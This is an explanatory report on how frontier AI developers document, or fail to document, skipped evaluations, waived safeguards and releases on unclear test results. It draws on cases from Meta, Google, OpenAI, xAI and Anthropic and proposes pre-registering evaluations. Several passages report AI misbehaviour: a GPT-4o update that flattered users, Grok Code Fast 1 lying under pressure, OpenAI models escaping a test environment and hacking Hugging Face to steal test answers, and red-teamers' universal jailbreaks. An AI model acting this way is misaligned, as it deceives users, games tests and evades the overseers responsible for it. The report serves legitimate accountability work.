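# Recording Decisions Not to Act in AI Safety Documentation

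## How a frontier AI model is released and what gets written down

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that develop them test each new model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, and publish an account of both, usually at release. These accounts can run past a hundred pages, nearly all of them about things the company did. Developers also decide not to act. For example, they may skip a test, do without a safeguard, or release a model despite unclear test results. Many of these decisions are sensible, but developers seldom record them at the time, so outsiders usually cannot tell a sensible omission from a careless one, or even learn that something was omitted.

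### Safety frameworks

On paper, a release starts from the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for, what it will do about them and who decides on release. Most frameworks rest on three ideas. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to inform a judgement about risk. A mitigation is a safeguard meant to reduce risk, such as a filter on the model's answers, a limit on who gets access, or monitoring of how people use it. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will apply specified mitigations.

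Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares all twelve. Every company has some mitigations for released models and some arrangement for oversight, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only nine state conditions under which they would halt a release. The texts change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and OpenAI's framework is a year older. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working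 on a replacement in August.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is a good example to follow because it spells out the steps. Meta released the current version on 8 April alongside an announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. For each danger, Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios, which describe how an AI system could help cause a catastrophe. In one, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. The thresholds depend on how much a model could contribute to such a scenario.

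| Meta's risk level | When a model belongs there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Meta can release it without specific mitigations for these dangers |
| High | Its release could substantially contribute to a scenario | Meta releases it only with tested mitigations that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Critical | Further development could already contribute substantially, or release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk | The same condition applies to release, and development continues only if the risk stays within acceptable levels |

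### One model, from training to release

In July 2026 Meta put its model Muse Spark 1.1 through this process. The model powers the company's assistant, Meta AI, and outside developers can call it from their own software through an API. Meta reported the results in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

Before a model is finished, staff working under Meta's framework set out what they expect it to be able to do, how the company plans to release it and how much computing power it will need. They also pick a reference class of comparable models, from Meta and other companies, to judge it against. These expectations shape which evaluations they run. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta concentrated on the API, where outside developers get the most freedom, and treated the added risk there as an upper bound for its other products.

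Meta has no fixed list of evaluations that every model must take. For example, a model that codes well enough will typically get cybersecurity tests, while a weaker one may never get them. Minor modifications of an existing model inherit its risk level without a new report. Anthropic likewise says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Both companies say the field is immature, which is a reasonable explanation, since a test that was hard last year may be trivial now. Still, somebody chooses the tests for each model and may leave one out because it looks irrelevant, costs too much, or the release date is too close.

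The evaluations that remain typically run on a version of the model without mitigations, to measure the risk before it is reduced. For cyberattacks, Meta has a written rule that staff start with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They score each category by the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the model stays under 75% in every category, it counts as "moderate or lower" and testing can stop. If it reaches 75% in any category, it provisionally counts as "high", and Meta will not release it in the planned form until staff have run harder tests, such as an attack on a whole network with standard defences. Meta has therefore decided in advance how to treat a model whose testing is unfinished. Risk levels in other areas depend more on judgement. In chemistry and biology, Meta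 compares the model's performance with that of human experts where it can, and then the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level.

Muse Spark 1.1 had mixed results on cybersecurity tests. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, it scored 92.9% with one attempt at each, up from 65.4% for its predecessor. On two other tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, it scored 0.8% and 0.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 14.8% and 26.0%. Meta concluded that it could not rule out "high" capability in cybersecurity, and applied the mitigations required for a "high" model.

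Those mitigations included refusals of dangerous requests, measures to deter persistent misuse, and systems that look for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time. Testers then tried to get past the refusals. In one test of catastrophic cyber misuse, 3.9% of the attacks on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.5.

A company can also drop a mitigation through a waiver, which is a decision not to meet an applicable requirement in a particular case. It might launch a model before its monitoring is ready, for example, or lift a filter for an important customer. If the requirement is loosely worded, the company may not even need a waiver. For models at the critical level, Meta promises tighter control over access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Somebody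 has to judge what is practicable, and a lenient judgement has much the same effect as a waiver.

The company then decides whether to release the model. At Meta, staff estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigations. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then ask for more testing, require further mitigations, or approve the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

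An ambiguous result, which neither shows that a model has crossed a threshold nor rules it out, is awkward for all of these people. OpenAI had one in August 2026 with an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its framework. After more evaluations, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later with stronger protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

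When a result is ambiguous, developers sometimes go ahead on the evidence they have instead of investigating further. Several releases in 2025 and 2026 have led to disputes over whether a company did so.

### What a system card leaves out

The public sees this process through a system card, in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and mitigations, usually at release. Meta calls its system cards preparedness reports, and the Muse Spark 1.1 report is one. In its framework, Meta promises that each report will contain the risk assessment, evaluation results, mitigations and rationale for release. It also promises to explain its redactions as far as it safely can.

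The Muse Spark 1.1 card reports results in detail, but it would be difficult to reconstruct the release decision from it. Its three-sentence governance section does not state who approved the release or what alternatives they considered. According to the abstract, Meta could not rule out that the model met the "high" threshold in chemistry and biology, but according to the governance section, the model reaches it. The difference did not affect the outcome, because Meta applied mitigations either way, but it leaves unclear how sure the decision-makers were at the time. For some of the background, including the company's security practices, readers also need the card for the previous model, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

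Omitted tests are harder still to detect. The Muse Spark 1.1 scorecard has some blank cells, and Meta gives reasons for them. Claude models refused so many of the chemistry and biology questions that Meta does not report their scores, and the older Muse Spark may have no figure where a test is new. Readers can spot these gaps because the rows are there. If staff had dropped a planned evaluation, or run a test in three versions and reported only one, the missing results would have no row. Nothing suggests that Meta did either with Muse Spark 1.1, but the card would look the same if it had.

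Some of the missing information probably exists inside the companies. For example, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI staff prepare Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports for the Safety Advisory Group before a release. The company then chooses which findings to publish with the model.

An omission becomes visible when it can be compared with an earlier statement. Anthropic's first framework called for evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic's policy page still includes this self-review (Anthropic, 2026). The lapses were small, and the company believed they posed minimal risk. The delay counted as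 a lapse only because Anthropic had published the interval. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance. These aims conflict somewhat, since a more flexible policy leaves less to comply with.

Under its current policy, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, separately from system cards. These reports must discuss noteworthy cases in which its mitigations deviated from what it had previously described, which should reveal some waivers. However, Anthropic decides which cases are noteworthy, possibly months after the event, and this requirement does not cover skipped evaluations.

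### The comparison with medicine

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. In a clinical trial, researchers give patients a treatment according to a set plan and usually compare them with similar patients who receive a different treatment or a placebo. Researchers testing a heart drug might count deaths, heart attacks and hospital stays, and measure blood pressure on several dates. Each extra measure gives a useless drug another chance to look good. With twenty independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who could pick their measure afterwards would therefore find a "success" in most trials of useless drugs. To prevent this, they name a primary outcome in advance, which is the measure by which the trial will be judged.

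A promise of this kind is only useful if other people can check it. A trial registry is a public database where researchers enter a trial, ideally before the first patient enrols, with its primary outcome and other parts of the plan. The best known is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. Later changes to an entry stay visible with their dates, so anyone can compare the results published in a journal with the original plan. Researchers have done this for a great many trials, and there is no comparable body of evidence about AI. The most important similarity between trials and AI evaluations is that an organisation with a stake in the result runs the tests and chooses what to publish, while other people bear the risk. The comparison is imperfect because a trial can take years and concerns one treatment, while developers may evaluate a model in weeks and keep changing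 it as they do so. The incentives also differ. A drug company hopes its trial will find an effect, whereas an AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities would usually prefer to find nothing, and can easily do so by using a weak test or leaving one out.

AI developers could borrow the method. Before testing a model, they could file a dated plan of the evaluations they intend to run and what they will do if the results are unclear. They could also keep a same-day log of each decision to skip an evaluation, waive a mitigation or release a model with ambiguous results, with reasons and names. It is an open question whether they should do this, and how far such records would make them answerable to anyone outside the company.

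## Three kinds of decision not to act, with documented cases

A log of decisions not to act would be useful only if two people looking at the same events made the same entry. Everyday language is too vague for that. Critics may say a company "skipped safety testing" whether it cancelled a test, never thought of one, or ran one and withheld the results. In each kind of decision below, someone knew about a step, could have taken it, and chose not to.

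| Kind of decision | What the developer decides | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped evaluation | Not to run a test on this model, although its safety framework, its own plan or its usual practice calls for one | A test that nobody thought of, or one that the developer ran and kept private |
| Waived mitigation | Not to meet a safeguard requirement that applies to this model | A requirement that, properly read, does not cover the model |
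| Release on an ambiguous result | To release the model when the evidence neither shows that it crossed a threshold nor rules that out, without the mitigations that a crossing would bring | A release in which the developer treats the threshold as crossed, to be safe |

Few real releases fit neatly into one row, because companies and their critics usually disagree about what happened. Many of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks whether AI companies follow their published safety policies. Its job is to find violations, so its claims are worth checking against the companies' own documents, which sometimes support the company's side.

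### Skipped evaluations

Developers sometimes report that they skipped part of a test. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It reports that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of whether a model can break into web applications, because staff had trouble moving the test onto the company's systems. This explanation would make a good log entry if it included a name and a date.

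Google's release a week later is harder to classify. On 12 February it upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model uses more computing power to reason before it answers. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the standard model, had scored 31.1%. The announcement contained no safety results, and Google published no system card with it.

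Under the framework then in force, Google had to assess the risks of a new frontier model before its first release, and again for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". More than doubling a score on a hard reasoning test looks like a material increase. But the same document lets Google skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", and Google judges when that is so.

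Google's explanation soon changed. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, and a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) reports Google's corrected position that it did not think the upgrade triggered its framework, but that it had done extra testing and would share the results shortly.

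On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Mowshowitz, the upgraded Deep Think was a configuration of this model, and Gallagher reaches the same conclusion more cautiously. If they are right, Google's first reply cited tests of the wrong model, and subscribers had spent a week using a frontier model that Google had not announced.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) nevertheless weakens the accusation by reporting a "full evaluation" that focused on Deep Think mode. In four of five areas, including biological weapons and manipulation, the model stayed below Google's alert thresholds, the early-warning levels set short of the critical ones. In cybersecurity it had reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but after further tests Google judged that it fell short of the critical level. The card doesn't date the testing, so Google may have finished it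 before 12 February and published late, or released the model first and tested it during the following week.

Google does not test every version because it assumes that when a model stays below an alert threshold, any model it develops before the next scheduled tests will stay below the critical level too. This reasoning could have justified not testing the new Deep Think for biological weapons risks, but not for cyberattack risks, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

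Google had also handled earlier versions of Deep Think differently. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think got its own safety review in 2025 because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. Google announced the first Gemini 3 version in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* and said that safety testers would get access before subscribers.

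Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the critics were missing the point because a model's ability now depends on how much computing power the user devotes to each question. He said anyone willing to build the right software around an existing model could already outperform Deep Think. He concluded that developers should measure what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of computing, and that if they did, releasing Deep Think would probably change little. Mowshowitz replied that a test was still needed, because Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar setup at launch if outsiders could match Deep Think's, and should have tested the new setup if they could not.

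The evidence fits late publication and a mistaken first reply at least as well as it fits a skipped evaluation. Either way, someone at Google decided that the upgrade did not trigger the framework, and that decision belongs in a log. Google has not said who made the decision, when they made it, or which model's scores they used.

### Waived mitigations

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the plainest example. In August 2025 it published a framework with an unusually clear rule: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

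This argument has some merit because people who want a bug fixed seldom give a model much reason to lie. But xAI meant the limit to guard against loss of control, and Gallagher points out that this risk is arguably greater with coding agents, which take actions on their own. An exemption for coding models would also have been more convincing if xAI had written it into the policy a week earlier. The limit was technically a condition for release, not a safeguard, but withholding a model is the strictest way to restrict access, so "waiver" is a fair term. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, which met the limit by one percentage point.

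GPT-5.3-Codex led to a more complicated argument about wording. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI lists the requirements for such a model in a table, including security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The worry is that such a model, if it had strong hacking skills and was used throughout the company, could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere.

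OpenAI put extensive safeguards against misuse in place. For misalignment, it had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for some months, but it reviewed their activity only after the fact. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. It added in a note that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

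The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's new AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not seem ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz agreed with Calvin in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026). According to Gallagher, Steven Adler, who has argued that AI companies should not grade their own work, also agreed.

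The framework's text partly supports both sides. The column of required safeguards does not mention autonomy, which favours the critics. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI describes the risk the safeguards address. If a model needs autonomy to pose that risk, requiring the safeguards for a model without autonomy would be odd. OpenAI also says elsewhere that it may require a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High capability in any area. That provision would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating alone already required the safeguards.

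Zach Stein-Perlman noticed the ambiguity before the dispute, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, his review of the document when it came out in April 2025. He listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of a High cybersecurity rating but added "probably", with a footnote saying that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. He had no reason to help OpenAI, which he called "very untrustworthy" on AI safety in the same post, so his footnote is good evidence that the wording was unclear. It also shows that a careful reader could spot the problem ten months before OpenAI did, and that OpenAI had plenty of time to fix the wording before a release depended on it.

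OpenAI waived a mitigation if the critics read the clause correctly, but by its own reading it had nothing to waive. A log limited to admitted waivers would miss both this case and xAI's, because each company said the rule did not apply to its model. To catch such cases, staff would also have to record each decision that a requirement does not apply.

A vague standard can remove the need for a waiver, as the misuse safeguards on the same model show. The framework requires these safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which Stein-Perlman thought could mean almost anything. OpenAI hired testers to attack the filter that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a filter on a whole range of harmful requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government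 body, found another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the testers' six were "not blocking", given their nature and the other layers of protection behind the filter, and said it would fix them. That judgment may well have been right. A rule against releasing a model with a known universal jailbreak would have forced OpenAI to delay the release or record a waiver, but OpenAI found that it had met the "sufficiently minimize" standard and so did neither.

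### Releases on ambiguous results

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged doubtful ideas and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's post-mortem of 2 May, the update had done well in standard tests and a small group of users who tried it had liked it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the testers' unease and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

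No threshold in OpenAI's framework covered flattery, so the GPT-4o case fits the definition only loosely. The case is still useful because companies rarely describe this kind of internal disagreement. OpenAI did so only after the release had gone wrong, and it probably would not have disclosed the testers' doubts if users had liked the update.

A month later, Anthropic also had an unresolved result. It could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold of significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the stronger protections required for a model that crosses the threshold, including tighter security for the model's weights and filters against questions about these weapons. Because Anthropic treated the threshold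 as crossed, this case was not a decision not to act.

Anthropic deserves credit for its choice, but it gave up less by being cautious than OpenAI would have. Filters against weapons questions affect few ordinary users, and Anthropic still released the model. OpenAI had no flattery filter to switch on, so caution would have meant holding back an update that its test users liked.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI took both approaches in a single system card. In cybersecurity, it followed the same logic as Anthropic. OpenAI had chosen three tests to match the skills that past severe attacks required: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and doing so consistently. It regarded strong results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so passing them could not settle whether a model was High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. For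 example, it completed 80% of the attack scenarios on simulated networks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 53%. However, it solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, an outside test by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI reasoned the other way on long-range autonomy. It had no robust test and no threshold for this ability, and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI set the question aside largely on judgement, and whether the disputed safeguards were necessary depended on that judgement.

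Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was inconsistent. He praised the company for treating the model as High in cybersecurity when it could not rule out that level of capability. He argued that, by the same principle, a developer that cannot rule out long-range autonomy must assume the model has it. This argument works even if OpenAI is right about the wording of its framework, so it is more damaging than the complaint about the wording.

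The evidence on autonomy was mixed:

- In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the firm found that the model "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages", which supports OpenAI.
- OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks.
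- On TerminalBench, the proxy that OpenAI names, Mowshowitz gives a score of 77.3%, up from 64% for the previous model.
- The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

A reasonable expert could have decided either way. But OpenAI had not said beforehand what result would change its mind, so no TerminalBench score could have contradicted the judgement.

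Anthropic has faced similar criticism. Brown complained that its decision to release Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, was too ad hoc. Mowshowitz agreed, and noted that Brown had also acknowledged how open Anthropic was about the decision. Calvin then asked why the complaint did not apply at least as much to OpenAI's finding on autonomy.

Incidents, like tests, can be ambiguous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked whether this met the framework's Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.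 Calvin thought it appeared to. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but conceded that the definition left room for doubt, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

Johnston also returned to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The models in the July incident had reportedly worked on their own for days, so by OpenAI's reading they should have had the misalignment safeguards. This is a strong point about the newer models, but it does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier.

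### Four things that look the same from outside

A test or safeguard may be missing because the company decided to do without it, but there are at least four other possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The company may never have considered the step. OpenAI's list of tests for launching the GPT-4o update did not include one for flattery, so staff had no such test to skip. A decision log cannot record a decision that nobody made, although an outsider who saw the list beforehand might have noticed the gap.

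A company may also have acted without publishing, as Google perhaps did with Deep Think. Readers then lack information, but the model is no more dangerous than if the company had published a full report. The harm is mostly that companies have less incentive to disclose. Calvin complained that those that disclose risks get scrutinised while those that publish nothing "get a free pass".

Reinterpreting a rule is harder to judge, because a company can do it in good faith. OpenAI says it was clarifying what it had always meant, and Stein-Perlman's footnote makes this believable, but nobody outside the company can check what its staff originally intended. A clarification in the summer of 2025 would have looked like ordinary maintenance, but OpenAI published its clarification together with the first model that the clarification excused.

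Finally, the company can change the rule. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, as explaining that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

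Karnofsky's account can support opposite conclusions. If a strict rule tempts staff to read ambiguous results as reassuring, relaxing it may make their evaluations more honest. Gallagher thinks the change instead confirms a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also objects that, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, so the company's detailed promises stayed voluntary. Both views have some force, and both imply that the most pressure falls on the people who classify unclear results, whose reasons the public seldom sees.

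A changed rule at least leaves a record, since Version 3.0 is numbered and dated and anyone can compare it with the version before. Google also revised its framework in April 2026, two months after the argument about Deep Think. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the revision, found the new text clearer about when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model. OpenAI promised in February that future versions of its framework would clarify the clause on misalignment safeguards.

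### The missing risk tiers

Sometimes the public evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company says it will assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It will then assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own mitigations.

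Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for any major model OpenAI had released since then: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described its older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

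| Explanation | What would have happened inside OpenAI | Public evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| It skipped the evaluations | Staff knew about the commitment and chose not to assess some categories | The system cards have no sections that match the four categories |
| It never considered the step | The people who prepared the releases worked from the older framework, and nobody raised the tiers | The published evaluations follow the older framework |
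| It acted but did not publish | Staff assigned the tiers and kept them internal | OpenAI says it monitors Astra for misalignment in all agentic uses, including training and evaluation, so some staff were working on loss of control |
| It reinterpreted the rule | Lawyers or managers decided that results under the older framework were enough | OpenAI's statement about how the two documents relate |
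| It changed the rule | OpenAI dropped the tiers | None: Nolan and Forlini mention no revision |

Reinterpretation has the most direct support, since OpenAI comes close to making that argument in its statement. But OpenAI does not say there whether it made the decision before the releases or arrived at this position once reporters asked. The explanation may also differ by category. Under the older framework, OpenAI tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and it rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, so a reader could make a fair guess at the missing tiers in those categories. For loss of control and manipulation, there may be no equivalent result to translate. The Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control, and OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025.

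OpenAI tied its safeguards to the tiers, so without a tier for loss of control, outsiders cannot tell which safeguards it had committed to or whether it waived any. It released the full GPT-5.6 without that tier in July, the same month it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

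## Pre-registering evaluations and the rule for unclear results

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy without ever having said which results would have led it to conclude otherwise. Developers could avoid this by pre-registering their evaluations, which means filing a dated plan of tests and decision rules before they know the results, in a place where they cannot change the plan without notice. A developer that has already said how it will treat an unclear score has less room to let a release date sway that decision.

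### Why the order matters

Suppose a model is above a dangerous threshold, and its developer has five variants of the relevant test, with different question formats or prompts. Each variant independently has a 20% chance of wrongly scoring the model below the threshold. If staff choose one variant in advance, the risk of false reassurance is 20%. If they run all five and publish the most reassuring result, the risk rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten variants, it is about 89%. This can happen without anyone misreporting a score.

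This calculation assumes that the variants are independent. Real variants share questions and quirks, so their errors tend to coincide, and the true risk is probably between 20% and 67%. Running several variants is still a good idea if the plan specifies how to combine their results. If the developer commits to following the majority result of five independent variants, the chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe is only about 6%. A stricter rule would count the model as dangerous after one bad score, but if a harmless model had a 20% chance of failing each variant, this rule would flag it 67% of the time.

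The choice of variant can change the conclusion in practice too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses how OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so it seemed to have made no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder format in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published, so OpenAI was not avoiding a known standard. But readers of OpenAI's report could not tell that the easier format might have masked an improvement.

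### What a plan has to fix

| What the plan fixes | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| The tests, and which variant counts | Publishing the most reassuring of several |
| The exact version of the model | Testing a weaker version than the one released |
| Whether safeguards are on or off | Mistaking a refusal for an inability |
| Prompts, tools and number of attempts | Getting a low score by making little effort |
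| How to count refusals and garbled answers | Dropping inconvenient answers |
| Which scores rule the danger in or out | Moving the line after seeing the score |
| What happens in between | Reading an unclear result in whichever way suits the release |

The model version is the easiest part of a pre-registered plan to enforce. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which is not a safety study, locked its prompts, pass marks and grading scripts before any data was collected. After every call, its software compared the model's identifier with the registered one and stopped if they differed. This is harder for AI developers because they keep changing a model until shortly before release. Their plan can name the version to test, but it also needs a rule for later changes.

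Safeguards can distort test results because a model that refuses to answer scores low on dangerous knowledge it may well have. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it still refused. OpenAI reported both sets of results for o1. Developers need both to know what a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do with the model and whether the safeguards work.

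Pre-registration is harder to time for an AI evaluation than for a clinical trial, where the data do not exist when researchers register the plan. A developer has working versions of its model for months, so staff could try every test privately and then "pre-register" the ones that came out well. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a fix for academic research that uses AI models to label data, in which researchers register the plan now and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

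To test this, they took two tasks with known answers, including spotting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which they presumed were all human-written. They looked for settings that produced a false finding on one model, then tried the same settings on the next one. The false finding disappeared in about 73% of cases. They also registered this experiment before running it on new models, and six of the seven false findings disappeared on the first of these.

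An AI developer could do the equivalent by registering its plan before it finishes training the version it will test. That would stop staff from choosing tests after looking at the results, but it would not necessarily fix a bad test. The false findings in the experiment often depended on quirks of one model, but a test that is too easy to fail, or that does too little to draw out a model's ability, would probably reassure its users about the next model too.

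### How much a clean result rules out

A plan also has to specify how much testing is enough. Say testers make 60 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all of them fail. A model that gave such help 5% of the time would still have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing, so the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5%. By the rule of three, after n independent attempts with no successes, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. Even at a 5% rate, an attacker who could try 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

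In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts reveal none | Prompts needed to get that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

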